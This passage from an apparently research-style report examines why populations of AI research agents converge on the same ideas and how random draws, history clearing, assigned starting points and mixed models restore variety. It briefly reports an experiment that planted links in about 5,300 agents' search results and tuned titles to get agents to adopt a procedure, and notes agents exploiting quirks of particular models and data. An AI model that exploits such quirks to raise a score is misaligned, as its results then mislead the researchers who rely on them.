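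Matches between groups weaken this protection because they move points to whichever group the judge rates higher. A hypothesis with no similar hypotheses gets no protection, since all its opponents come from other groups. The system also gives more matches to new and top-ranked hypotheses, which helps new ones get evaluated but leaves less compute for older ones in the middle of the ranking.

### What happens to the leaders

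The evolution agent writes new hypotheses based mainly on the top-ranked ones. It can add evidence, simplify a hypothesis, make it more practical or combine it with others. Most of these changes keep the search close to the top-ranked hypotheses. With one kind of prompt, the agent instead writes a hypothesis that diverges from a set of existing ones. This can make the pool more diverse, but the divergent hypothesis then has to win matches under the same judge before the system develops it much further.

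A new version of a hypothesis joins the tournament alongside its parent, so a bad revision can't destroy a good hypothesis. *HypoEvolve* (2026), which presents a related system based on a genetic algorithm, describes the co-scientist's tournament as running within an expanding pool. An unusual hypothesis can therefore stay in the pool after losing, but it may never become a parent.

The proximity agent has the clearest connection to diversity. It estimates how similar the hypotheses are, taking the research goal into account, and groups related ones. Google DeepMind (2026) says its purpose is to help ensure "a diverse, comprehensive exploration of the research space". The agent affects the search by removing duplicates and helping to choose which hypotheses compete against each other, but it doesn't write hypotheses itself. It also shows the scientist which ideas belong together.

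Removing duplicates makes a pool of hypotheses less crowded but doesn't add new directions. Suppose ten hypotheses cover four mechanisms, split 6-2-1-1, and those that share a mechanism restate the same idea. If the agent keeps one hypothesis per mechanism, the effective number of directions rises from 2.4 to 4, even though the pool covers the same four mechanisms as before. Too broad a definition of "duplicate" could even remove useful variation. For example, two hypotheses about virus tails might involve different proteins and need different experiments.

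The meta-review agent looks for patterns across the reviews and debates, and the system adds its conclusions to the other agents' prompts. If reviewers keep finding that hypotheses lack a control experiment, the system can tell every agent to include one. But this can also spread a preference. If the judge often marks down routes that don't involve viruses, the added feedback may make every agent less likely to propose them, even in parts of the pool where the criticism doesn't apply. When Baumann and colleagues had a model revise papers using AI reviews, the papers became more alike in a similar way.

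The meta-review agent also writes an overview of the leading hypotheses, which the generation agent can use to find neglected areas. This may spread or narrow the pool, depending on whether the agents treat the overview as a list of gaps or as a guide to which kinds of hypotheses win. Keeping separate lessons for each group of hypotheses would reduce the risk of narrowing.

### Compared with an archive of niches

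The co-scientist has many of the parts of a quality-diversity algorithm, but its selection rule is different.

| Part of a quality-diversity algorithm | In the co-scientist |
|---|---|
| An archive of earlier candidates | Present, as the growing pool |
| New candidates made from old ones | Present, through the evolution agent |
| A measure of quality | Present, as the Elo rating |
| Descriptors | Partly present, as similarity groups without named axes |
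| Competition within niches | Partly present, since similar hypotheses meet more often but share one rating scale |
| A reserved place for the best of each kind | Missing |
| Parents drawn from every niche | Missing, since the evolution agent favours the leaders |

Suppose the Imperial pool has 100 hypotheses in five groups, one per research direction, and the top ten are all about virus tails. If the evolution agent takes its parents from the top ten, every ordinary revision starts from a hypothesis about virus tails. MAP-Elites would pick each group's best hypothesis as a parent 20% of the time.

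The tail hypothesis was right, so the concentrated search would have been the better choice here. A tournament may suit a scientist who wants the single most likely explanation, but an organisation choosing projects for 100 research agents needs several good directions, and the top ten hypotheses would give it only one.

The missing parts wouldn't be hard to add. The proximity agent already groups hypotheses, so the system could use the highest-rated one in each group as a parent and include it in the final overview. Each of these hypotheses would need to meet a minimum standard. The groups would also need to stay fairly stable, because a hypothesis could otherwise lose its place when the agent regrouped them.

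Even then, the protection would apply only within one run. If 100 scientists started separate runs with the same goal, most runs could pick the same winner, as 97 of the 100 copies did in the example at the start. A single archive shared by all the runs would address this.

### What Google's tests measured

Google's researchers first checked whether a higher Elo rating meant a better answer. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, higher-rated answers were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct 78.4% of the time. This supports using the tournament to find correct answers, but the test rewards convergence because each question has only one correct answer.

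"Towards an AI co-scientist" also reports that, across 203 research goals, the best ratings rose as the system spent more time on a goal. The system's own judge produced these ratings, so the rise mainly shows that the hypotheses suited that judge better. The ratings could have risen whether the search found better versions of one idea or several new ideas.

Experts rated outputs from the co-scientist and three individual language models on 11 biomedical goals. The co-scientist scored highest for both novelty and impact, averaging 3.64 and 3.09 out of 5. The experts also ranked the four systems' outputs from best to worst, and the co-scientist had the best average rank, at 2.36. A random order would give each system an average of 2.5, so this lead is small, and 11 goals are too few to say much about it.

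The laboratory results are stronger evidence that the system can produce useful hypotheses. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, experts chose five existing drugs from its suggestions, and three of them inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory. One of three further candidates with less previous evidence also inhibited them. In a project on liver scarring, the system proposed three kinds of drug target, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in lab-grown human liver tissue.

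The microbiologists at Imperial had already confirmed the virus-tail explanation in experiments, but had not published it, when the system ranked it first. The match is impressive, but it was a smaller leap than it may sound, because the background material they provided included their group's 2023 paper reporting that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. Another of the system's suggestions was new to the microbiologists, and they began to investigate it, which is a small sign of useful variety in the final list.

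None of these tests measured how different the hypotheses were from one another. Laboratory tests of a few selected hypotheses can't measure this, because a system that explored only one kind of explanation could pass them whenever that kind was right. A direct test would run the co-scientist on the same goal 20 times with the proximity agent and the divergent prompts, and 20 times without them. Counting the different directions in each run's pool of hypotheses would show whether these parts keep a single search varied, and counting them among the top hypotheses from each set of 20 runs would show whether they also stop separate searches from settling on the same answer.

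### Results from a reimplementation

The closest available test comes from Tang and Yang, who built a simplified version of the co-scientist as one of their five frameworks and ran it with models other than Gemini. Agents wrote competing hypotheses, then reviewed, ranked and evolved them, followed by a meta-review. Their summary of the framework mentions no agent that groups similar hypotheses or removes duplicates. Their result is therefore useful evidence about tournaments, but not much evidence about the parts of Google's system that are meant to protect variety.

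The ideas from this version had a breadth (mean distance between ideas) of 0.563, compared with 0.599 for human papers and 0.546 for a single prompt without a tournament. The tournament version closed about a third of the gap between the single prompt and the human papers. Its ideas were also farther from their seed papers than the single prompt's were (0.328 against 0.265), but closer than later human papers were.

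This suggests that a tournament doesn't have to make the final ideas more alike than simple prompting does. The tournament may not be the cause, however, because the agents could also search for more papers, which wasn't possible with the single prompt. Search alone wasn't enough, since two other frameworks with the same access did no better than 0.548. Another possible cause is the instruction to rank hypotheses by novelty as well as by significance, feasibility and testability.

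Because the breadth figure compares the final ideas of different runs, it doesn't measure how varied each tournament was before it picked a winner.

### Other ways to vary the hypotheses

Some multi-agent systems try to create variety earlier, by changing who proposes and criticises the ideas. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies*, start from a published paper and give each agent the academic background of one of its authors. They used 144 papers on language technology and 953 author profiles, which included details such as research interests and earlier publications. The first ideas come from the paper, its references and one of ten methods of scientific discovery, such as proposing a hypothesis and deducing its consequences. The agents then criticise and refine the ideas while the system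 plans new literature searches.

Chen and Zhang report that their system's ideas were more diverse and more novel than those from earlier systems, and that their quality fell between that of rejected and accepted submissions to the ICLR conference. Unlike a tournament between hypotheses, the profiles give the agents real differences to work from. But coauthors often have similar backgrounds, and the same model still has to simulate how each of them would think. Profiles from researchers in distant fields would probably make the agents differ more, but might produce ideas that nobody on the team could evaluate.

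*HypoEvolve* discusses SciAgents, a materials research system that gets its variety from a network of scientific concepts. The system picks a path through the network, and its agents develop a hypothesis that connects the concepts on that path. Randomness in the path can bring together concepts that the model would rarely combine unprompted. Because the agents still interpret the connection, two different paths can lead to the same familiar experiment.

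Another option is to evolve the agents themselves by varying their instructions, their roles or how they work together. Shahhosseini and colleagues suggest that searching over agents instead of ideas could make the results more creative. Such a search could keep a team that regularly produces unusual hypotheses, even if its first few lose their matches. It would also need many more attempts, because each team must be judged on a whole set of hypotheses. If each team is scored by its best Elo rating, selection will favour teams that have learned to produce what the judge prefers, and separate teams could again converge on the same kind of hypothesis.

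## Deciding what agents see of each other's work and of their own history

Research agents that can't see each other's work may repeat the same experiments. If they can see it, they repeat less and can build on one another's results, but they also tend to converge on whichever approach is doing best. Seeing a record of its own earlier work can also narrow an agent's search, because the agent keeps returning to the plan it started with.

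### What agents gain from sharing

*CORAL* (2026) describes runs in which four agents tried to improve the same program and could start from one another's versions. On a task that involved speeding up low-level code, 36% of attempts built on another agent's version. Those attempts led to improvements 17% of the time, compared with 9% for all attempts, and produced 66% of the new records. Agents are likely to borrow versions that already score well, which probably explains part of this advantage.

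The agents' strategies also overlapped. The keywords in two agents' attempts had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.43. If two lists are equally long, that similarity means about 60% of the keywords in each list also appear in the other, although *CORAL* takes it to mean that more than half of each agent's vocabulary was unique.

Sharing spreads warnings as well as good results, as in *A Society of AI Scientists* (November 2026), led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall. According to Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies, shared them on a preprint server and exchanged about 9,500 messages. They started a journal, whose agent editor found serious faults in the code of three submissions. A hundred seconds after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark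 answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it.

### Crowding around an early leader

The same project ran controlled trials of sharing scores. Maier reports that agents shown each other's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring, but doesn't say how large the effect was.

Early scores can easily make the worse approach look better. Suppose approach B is one point better than approach A, but each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. After one test of each, A looks better 36% of the time, and if every agent then joins the apparent leader, the population abandons the better approach. Averaging 20 tests of each reduces that risk to 6%. Promising approaches that start slowly are also at a disadvantage, and more tests at the same stage won't remove it.

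In *Athanor* (2026), four agents trying to improve a language model through post-training crowded onto the same work. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same public dataset as their main source, and they only ever looked at 43 of the 447 available datasets. For almost 16 hours, they interacted only by reading each other's files. Then they began exchanging notes and trained models, and by the fourth day all four were refining a single model. Agents started two new lines of work with other data but dropped both when they scored lower. A new line has little chance if it must quickly beat a model that four agents have been improving for days.

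The agents agreed on a dataset so early that their shared prior probably explains much of their initial choice, although some may have copied others. Sharing then removed most of the remaining differences.

The society of 936 agents also produced few new ideas, despite its communication. Its largest research thread was continual learning, training a model on new material without losing what it learned before. Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues compared the agents' 125 core studies on this subject with 166 human-written papers from major conferences.

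| Share of studies that | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agents had built themselves, without proposing a solution.

The comparison favours the human papers, because conference reviewers had already selected them, partly for novelty. It also can't show whether sharing helped or hurt, because there was no matching society of isolated agents. In a separate comparison with 202 human preprints, two Gemini models rated the agents' work only 0.39 points lower for novelty on a 10-point scale. But the project also tested 21 setups in which a model judged studies from their text alone, and all failed a basic check using scrambled text, so the counts of new methods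 and benchmarks are probably the better evidence.

### Choosing what to share and when

An organisation can share everything immediately, wait before sharing, share topics without scores, or divide the agents into groups that exchange work occasionally.

| What agents see | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | Good results and warnings spread quickly | Everyone follows an early leader |
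| Everything, but only at intervals | Agents can test several approaches before one is visibly ahead | Errors and duplicated work last until the next exchange |
| Current topics without scores | Agents can avoid duplicating work | Agents don't know which results are worth building on |
| Their own group's work, with occasional exchange | Groups can check claims independently | Groups built on one model may still choose the same directions |

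When agents share everything, much depends on what they see first. In *Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), 13 agents worked for nearly 12 days on setting a language model's weights without training data. The agents chose their own tasks and published 1,703 contributions to a shared record. They built on one another's work, as their best method drew on a history of 145 contributions from 15 accounts.

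For five days, however, the agents searched narrowly. Zhang and colleagues then added views that showed where the search was concentrated and listed neglected branches, and told eight of the agents to read them first. Within a day, agents began experimenting with a different part of the model, and changes to that part became part of the best method. There was no comparison run without the new views, so the agents might have moved there anyway.

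The system also recommends contributions to build on, using the score

$$U(v) = 100\,Q(v) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n(v)+1}} + \frac{100D}{\sqrt{1+\rho(v)}}$$

Here Q is the contribution's rank by performance, from 0 to 1, and n is the number of later contributions by others that build on it. N is the number of follow-on contributions in the whole project, and ρ is the number of other contributions with nearly the same description. C and D set how much weight to give neglected and unusual work.

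Suppose N is 1,000, C is 15 and D is 0.5. The top result, with 200 descendants and 99 near-copies, scores 100 + 2.8 + 5, or about 108. A result that ranks above only 30% of the others but has no descendants or near-copies scores 30 + 39.4 + 50, or about 119, so the system would recommend it first. But because ρ depends on descriptions, an agent could get the full bonus by rewording a familiar idea.

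When agents share results later, approaches that start poorly have more time to improve. In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) propose periodic conferences so that agents can test divergent approaches before the population sees which one leads. Their design has run with about ten thousand agents, but they haven't compared it with other ways of organising them. The delay also didn't stop groups from agreeing early. When a human asked only for better pre-training of language models, the groups read the literature and converged on building large models from smaller trained ones.

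The design did show one benefit of isolation. Several groups that had never exchanged a message tested the same claim about this technique and didn't all reach the same answer. If they had seen one another's results, they might have settled the disagreement too soon.

Sharing topics without scores hides the leader but still lets agents avoid work that someone else has started. But the topics can influence new proposals, since Aguilar Martín found that models move towards the examples in their prompts. It would be safer to keep the list hidden and have each agent submit its plan to a system that reports only whether another agent is already working on something similar.

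Another option is to let agents ask for help when they are stuck. *Ask on Demand* (2026) tested this on tasks in simulated apps and an online shop. In the app tasks, agents that could ask for help explored more diversely than agents using any other method tested, but their total coverage was no greater than that of independent agents. In the shop, they overlapped slightly more than independent agents did, but together they looked at more distinct products. An organisation should therefore measure both how much its agents differ from one another and how many directions they cover together.

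Like the islands in an island model, isolated groups that all use one language model work best with different starting directions.

An organisation can apply different sharing rules to different kinds of information. Data, tools and bug reports are worth sharing immediately, because withholding them mostly wastes effort. The organisation can withhold scores until each approach has had a fair trial. A serious safety problem or a clearly successful result would justify an exception.

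### Conversations that stop moving

Agents' work may also narrow simply because they keep responding to what they have already written. Kong, Lai and colleagues had three copies of a model talk to each other with no topic, task or outside information (*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, 2026). They ran three conversations of 1,000 rounds with each of five models, then used embeddings to measure how far each ten-round block had moved from the first block.

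The conversations moved away from their starting point at first, and then the distance levelled off. Over the last 500 rounds, their average cosine distance from the first ten rounds was only 0.192, even though the models kept introducing new words. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length ranged more widely.

Kong and colleagues then tried thirteen kinds of intervention, mostly in conversations of 200 rounds:

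- They changed the sampling temperature, the length of replies and the method of choosing words.
- They removed the models' memory, or changed which memories the models retrieved.
- They tried other prompts, including distinct personas and an explicit request for diversity.
- They mixed different models, used versions with fewer safety restrictions, and changed the number of participants.
- They reduced the models' tendency to agree by altering their internal activity, and trained a model to produce more diverse output.
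- They used other systems for organising the agents, and inserted random material every 30 rounds.

None of these reliably restored diversity. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased one model's vocabulary about 36-fold, but its distance from the starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training for diversity made separate conversations differ more from one another, but only because each degenerated into its own repetitive nonsense.

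Each condition had only three conversations per model, so the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. "Collapse" is a strong word for some of the results, since the range of meanings within a conversation, measured by a Vendi score scaled by the number of texts, fell by only 0.020 between the early and late parts. The clearer finding is that the conversations stopped reaching new subjects.

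A single model responding to its own output showed the same early movement and later slowing, so this doesn't require exchange between agents. The team also found that parts of one model's network that retrieve and repeat earlier patterns became more active as the conversation went on. Research agents may do better, because experiments give them information they didn't write themselves.

### The model or the structure of the group

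Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, attribute the loss of diversity more to how agents interact than to the model. They call the narrowing effect of interaction "structural coupling". They analysed more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 AI topics. In most of their experiments, three copies of DeepSeek-V3 discussed a topic for a few rounds and wrote one proposal, and 50 separate groups worked on each topic.

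Groups with a leader show the effect most clearly. Their proposals on a topic had a Vendi score of 2.3, compared with 3.1 for groups of equals, and the gap was similar at three sampling temperatures. In one discussion of reinforcement learning, the leader told one agent to examine exploration and the other to examine scaling. Neither suggested a different direction, and the final proposal combined ideas from within the leader's plan. Agents opened their replies with phrases of agreement in about 61% of sessions with a leader, and used phrases of disagreement in fewer than 1%.

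Adding agents to a group increased variety only slightly. Going from three agents to seven raised the average Vendi score on a topic from 3.09 to 3.32.

Other results from the study fit the structural explanation less well. When Chen and colleagues combined proposals from all the topics, groups with a leader scored higher for diversity than groups of equals (6.9 against 5.6). Those scores partly reflect differences between topics, so the comparison within a topic is more useful to an organisation whose agents all work on one problem.

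Having agents write independently before a discussion also gave mixed results. The paper recommends it because it made the early stages of discussions more varied. But in a controlled test with agents playing senior researchers, it lowered the diversity of the final proposals within a topic from 3.13 to 2.67. With agents playing first-year doctoral students, it made almost no difference.

One possible explanation is that when agents write independently before a discussion, ideas vary more within each group but less between groups. Suppose every agent draws from the same few favourite ideas. If the agents speak in turn, the first speaker's random choice can send each group in a different direction. If they all write first, most groups begin with the same favourites and may combine them into similar proposals. An organisation that runs many groups should therefore compare the groups' final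 proposals as well as the ideas within each discussion.

The model matters too. When the groups of simulated students used three different models instead of three copies of DeepSeek-V3, with the same structure, their average score rose from 2.76 to 3.40. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.1 tended to stay in a narrow range under every structure they tried, which suggests that changing the structure can't fully remove this limit.

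The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. Kong and colleagues mainly measured how far one long conversation moved, while Chen and colleagues compared the results of many short ones. An experiment could test their explanations against each other by using one model, a real research task and equal computing budgets. It would separately vary whether agents see each other's work and whether they regularly restart without their conversation history.

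If agents working alone cover many more directions than agents that see each other's work, interaction causes much of the narrowing. If clearing the history widens the range even for agents working alone, their own history is part of the cause. If all four conditions produce the same few directions, the shared prior is probably the main limit. Repeating the experiment with another model would show how much the answer depends on the model.

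Until this is tested directly, the most plausible view is that the shared prior limits the initial range of ideas and that interaction can narrow it further. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's first product ideas were less varied than people's, even without any interaction. Adding a leader reduced diversity within a topic even though the model stayed the same.

### Clearing an agent's own history

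A research agent's history includes its files and its conversation. The files hold the code, data and results, while the conversation also records why the agent chose its approach and what it planned to do next. Clearing only the conversation lets the agent reconsider its plan without repeating the work.

*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Microsoft Research on 13 long research and engineering tasks. The researchers first ran the same agent eight times on each task. On one programming problem, the runs levelled off at scores from 68 to 100 and stayed far apart even with much more computing.

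To see whether the runs were pursuing different ideas, the team made a two-dimensional map of the submitted programs. A language model rewrote each program as a description of what it did, so that coding style would matter less. The model then judged which descriptions in each group of three were most alike. An algorithm used these judgments to place similar programs close together on the map.

Across five tasks, the map agreed on average with 85% of the judgments the team had held back when making it. Chance would give 50%, and assuming that programs from the same run are more alike gave 56%. The map therefore captures the model's judgments well, but an expert might not make the same ones. Most runs stayed in one region, which the team calls an idea basin, although on a scheduling task the regions overlapped and runs moved freely between them. The agents periodically replaced their conversation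 with a summary, but this wasn't enough to move them to another region.

Fork-and-flush works as follows:

1. Four agents start with no files, and each gets about 6% of the computing budget. The highest-scoring one continues alone.
2. When the run has used a third of the budget, the system makes four copies of that agent's files and starts a new conversation with each copy.
3. Each copy gets about 6% of the budget. The highest-scoring one continues, and the system discards the others.
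4. The system repeats the second and third steps when the run has used two-thirds of the budget.

The table gives average scores on a scale where 0 is the worst run on a task and 1 is the best. The two columns use different sets of runs, so they aren't directly comparable.

| Method | All 13 tasks | 11 tasks in the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| One continuous run | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Best of four separate runs, each with a quarter of the budget | 0.54 | – |
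| Clearing the conversation without making copies | – | 0.55 |
| Making copies without clearing the conversation | – | 0.57 |
| Fork-and-flush | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Clearing the conversation and running four copies worked better together than either did alone, probably because the effect of clearing is unpredictable. Clearing alone lowered the average score on five of the 11 tasks, but with four copies the system can discard the restarts that go badly. In one run on a packing problem, three copies stayed close to the old approach, while the fourth moved to a different region and got the best result.

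Fork-and-flush had the highest average on 12 of the 13 tasks. On the remaining task, code-breaking, a single continuous run solved about 155 problems on average, compared with 145 for fork-and-flush. Clearing the conversation may do more harm when progress depends on a long line of reasoning that the files don't fully record.

Copies are also most useful when separate runs produce different results. Cai and colleagues tested this using logic problems of adjustable difficulty. Results varied most when a model did about half as well as a strong conventional solver, and little when the problems were very easy or very hard. A few independent runs at the start can therefore show whether making copies is worthwhile.

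Fork-and-flush selects on score alone. A new approach has to outscore the other copies after using only about 6% of the budget, so the system may discard one that needs longer to develop. In some rounds, the team told two of the four copies to try a fundamentally different approach. One of these two copies won 46% of the time, against the 50% expected if the instruction had no effect. This suggests the instruction didn't improve a copy's chances of winning, but the win rate doesn't measure whether those copies explored more widely.

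The method was designed to improve one run, and it doesn't keep a population spread out. If 100 agents used it on the same problem, they could all move to the same high-scoring approach. An organisation that wants several approaches could instead keep the best copy from each region of the map, as MAP-Elites does with cells, and give each one to a different agent to develop.

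## Bringing in variation from outside the model

Controlling what agents see can slow a population's loss of diversity, but copies of one model still start with the same prior. To make them start differently, an organisation needs exogenous variation, meaning differences between agents that come from outside the shared model. The model still makes part of the choice, whatever the source of that variation.

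| Source | What comes from outside | What the model still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | A number | The options, their weights and how to carry out the one drawn |
| Assigned starting point | A direction that a person chose | The specific ideas and experiments |
| Another model | A partly different prior | Everything |
| Researcher profile | A person's publications, tools and interests | Which projects follow from them |
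| Unfamiliar papers | Questions and methods the agent wouldn't have looked for | How they bear on the problem |
| Surprising data | Observations the model didn't predict | Which ones matter, and why |

### Choosing a project by lot

Fantl (2026), in *Dear autonomous researcher*, describes a study in which the research group Averroes Labs let 120 frontier AI agents each choose an AI safety project. Their free choices overlapped as much as an even spread over about 60 projects would. With a weighted random draw, the same agents overlapped only as much as an even spread over about 890. The procedure, meant for agents choosing their own direction within a broad field, is as follows:

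1. Split the field into five to ten distinct options and list two or three example projects under each.
2. Give each option a weight for how much promising work it contains, judging by the example projects. Don't lower a weight because the option seems crowded.
3. Draw one option according to the weights, using a real random number generator, such as a line of Python code.
4. Split that option into narrower ones and repeat the first three steps until the draw lands on a single question that a first experiment could test.
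5. Work on that question.

Suppose every agent lists the same three options with weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. If each agent takes the option with the highest weight, they all choose the first. If each instead draws at random according to the weights, two agents choose the same option with probability 0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345, as if there were 2.9 equally popular options. These effective numbers of options multiply across levels, so four levels, each equivalent to 5.5 options, would spread the agents over the equivalent of about 915 equally popular projects, even if their lists were identical.

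The figure of 890 can't be the effective number of directions as calculated earlier, because 120 agents can choose at most 120 projects. The letter doesn't say how the study calculated it, but an estimate based on pairs of agents would fit:

$$\hat N = \frac{n(n-1)/2}{\text{number of pairs that chose the same project}}$$

With n = 120, there are 7,140 pairs. An estimate of 60 means about 119 pairs coincided, and one of 890 means about 8 did. For the same choices, the earlier formula would give about 40 and 106, because it also counts each agent as matching itself. The estimate of 890 is imprecise, since eight coincidences are compatible with anything from about 450 to 2,000. But the fall from 119 coincidences to 8 is much too large to be due to chance.

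This crowding is milder than in the example where 97 of 100 copies chose one project. If 16 agents chose the same project and the other 104 all chose different ones, there would be 120 matching pairs.

The agents wrote all the options and set all the weights themselves. Agents that listed options and then took their favourite weren't clearly more spread out than agents with no help, so the spread came from the draw. Although the draw can't select a project that no agent lists, it can pick a broad option that an agent would have passed over, and the agent then has to think of projects within it.

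Averroes Labs couldn't measure how much the draw lowers project quality, but the earlier portfolio of three independent directions, with chances of success of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, illustrates the trade-off. Suppose three agents each draw a direction with weights proportional to these chances, and agents on the same direction succeed or fail together. Compared with putting all three on the best direction, the average agent's chance of success falls from 0.3 to 0.23, but the chance of at least one success rises from 0.30 to 0.40. Assigning one agent to each direction would raise it to 0.50, so drawing achieves about half of the gain from coordination without any communication. This assumes that the weights reflect the true chances, and a model with poor judgement would do worse.

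The draw also helps only if agents use it. Averroes Labs tested whether agents would adopt it from a web page by putting a link to its letter in the search results of about 5,300 agents, which ran on six Claude and GPT models. Across the roughly 50 versions it tested, changing only the title raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that ran the procedure from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. Commands in the title or opening line made agents skip the letter. None of the 221 OpenAI agents doing a literature review opened it. An organisation that controls its agents' instructions should include the procedure in them, because voluntary adoption depends on small details.

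### Copies that used the same dice

A source of randomness has to be different for each agent. Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice*, an experiment from a website that copies of Claude build, shows what happens when it isn't. In November 2026, the experiment gave seven small choices to 320 fresh copies of one Claude model, in eight groups of 40. The copies couldn't communicate, and predictions were recorded beforehand. One choice was a whole number from 1 to 100.

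| Instruction | Most common answers | Different numbers among 40 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 37 (all 40 copies) | 1 |
| Give an answer that few others will give | 60 (18 copies), 76 (5) | 14 |
| The same, with a warning that their surroundings are shared | 58 (9), 86 (9), 61 (6) | 14 |
| The same, plus a private token | None more than twice | 32 |
| The same, plus a name | None more than three times | 35 |
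| The same, plus a shuffled list | None more than three times | 31 |
| The same, with permission to use tools | None more than four times | 33 |

Forty dice with a hundred sides would produce 33.1 different numbers on average.

When the copies had to differ, most looked for something random instead of relying on their own taste. They found a session identifier in their surroundings and reduced it to a number by hand. But every copy had the same identifier, so 18 of them got 60. Two copies from this group would give the same number about 22% of the time, compared with 1% if they had rolled dice.

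Warning them about this produced new clusters at 58 and 86. Copies that reason alike about what the others will do are also likely to make the same correction. This is a good reason for the Averroes procedure's rule against lowering an option's weight because the option seems crowded.

One of the seven choices was closer to choosing research. The site offered twelve of its own programmes of work, and all 40 copies in the group that only had to answer chose the same one. One copy explained that it had picked the programme it could finish and check in a single night, which is a sensible reason but applied equally to the other 39 copies.

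The experiment used one model and mostly trivial choices, so its percentages are weak evidence about research agents. The practical lesson, that each agent needs its own source of randomness, applies more generally. The date, the task description and a project identifier are usually the same for every agent, so agents can't use them to make different random choices. A random number generator also gives every agent the same numbers if they all run it with the same fixed seed, which programmers often set so that they can repeat a result. Ten separate coin tosses for each agent are enough to choose among 1,024 equally likely projects.

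### Starting points that people assign

A random draw still selects from a list the model wrote. In Wen and colleagues' experiment on training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one, people supplied the starting points. For example, they suggested that one agent use tools for examining a model's internals and that another consider reweighting the training data. The nine agents otherwise decided for themselves what to try.

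Wen and colleagues tracked the team's variety over time by having Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, including self-training, data filtering, distillation and changes to the loss function. At each step, they calculated the Shannon entropy of the families across the agents still working. With nine agents, the maximum is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, reached when every agent works in a different family. Entropy fell quickly in the team without assigned directions, while the directed team stayed spread out. The families are broad, so this measure misses variety within each one.

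The directed team, which also reached the much higher score of 0.97, needed 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

Development runs before the main experiment also suggest that the source of the starting points matters. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents made much worse progress. Many of the ideas concerned self-training, which the undirected agents had also converged on. Extra rounds of sampling and debate reduced the problem but didn't remove it. However, these ideas were also more specific than the human starting points, so agents had less freedom to change course after a bad result. The runs therefore don't show how well Claude would write a list of vague directions.

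The winning methods didn't all work elsewhere. Anthropic reports that the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on coding. Wen and colleagues also tried one method with Claude Sonnet 4 and the company's production training system. The method estimates which of the weak model's labels are likely to be wrong and corrects them using the strong model's own judgements. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but according to the technical report it scored 0.78 on the original problem, well below the best.

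Wen and colleagues suspect they didn't extract the larger model's judgements well enough, since they tried only one simple method. They also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data. Different starting points can't prevent this when every agent tries to raise the same score on the same dataset. Giving agents different datasets as well would make it harder for one quirk to shape all their results.

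Writing nine starting points by hand is easy, but writing a hundred would be tedious. Someone could instead write ten problems and ten kinds of evidence, and let each agent privately draw one of the 100 combinations. Some combinations would make no sense, so an agent should be able to reject one and draw again.

### Mixing models

Donaghy and Rastogi provide the most encouraging evidence for using several models. They tested a mixed team of four searches on the programming game Core War, using GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. With the same number of calls, the mixed team filled far more of the archive than single-model teams did.

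After each round, every search sent its best program to the others. In the mixed team, 42% to 48% of the programs a search received belonged in cells its own archive hadn't filled. In single-model teams, the share was 35% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 9% to 14% for the other three models. The models were therefore finding different kinds of program.

The result for quality is less certain. Donaghy and Rastogi's table gives the mixed team a QD-score of 45.90 and the single-model teams 29.85, but according to the caption of their graph, the single-model teams had the highest QD-score through the final round. The table also combines all the single-model teams, so it doesn't show whether the mixed team covered more cells than the best of them.

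Different models seem to overlap more when they write research ideas than when they write Core War programs. In Tang and Yang's study, mixing models would close only about a third of the gap in breadth between the agents' ideas and human papers. One likely reason is that models learn what makes a promising research project from much the same papers, whereas Core War programs use an obscure assembly language, so differences in how models write code have a large effect.

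Before paying for several models, an organisation can have each one write 50 proposals on the organisation's own problem and count the good directions that only one model proposes. If a second model adds almost no good directions, the money would be better spent on other sources of variation.

Mixing models may matter more when models learn repeatedly from one another's output. Hodel and West (2025) tested this in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, using copies of two small language models. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies and trained each copy on its share. The copies then generated new text, which Hodel and West pooled, shuffled and divided again for the next round of training.

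Hodel and West scored the models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. A single model did best at first but got worse quickly as it trained on its own output. Over ten rounds, using four models gave the best average score. When they extended one version of the experiment to 20 rounds, the best number of models kept rising. They hypothesize that models with different training can correct one another's errors, while a model that learns only from itself can't recover what it has lost.

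Hodel and West's experiment suggests that one model can be turned into several different ones by fine-tuning copies of it on different literature. However, perplexity doesn't measure the range of a model's research ideas, and agents that read an archive don't usually retrain on it. Another disadvantage is that each copy learns from less material. The group of 16 in the experiment began with relatively poor predictions and improved only over time.

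### Profiles, papers and data

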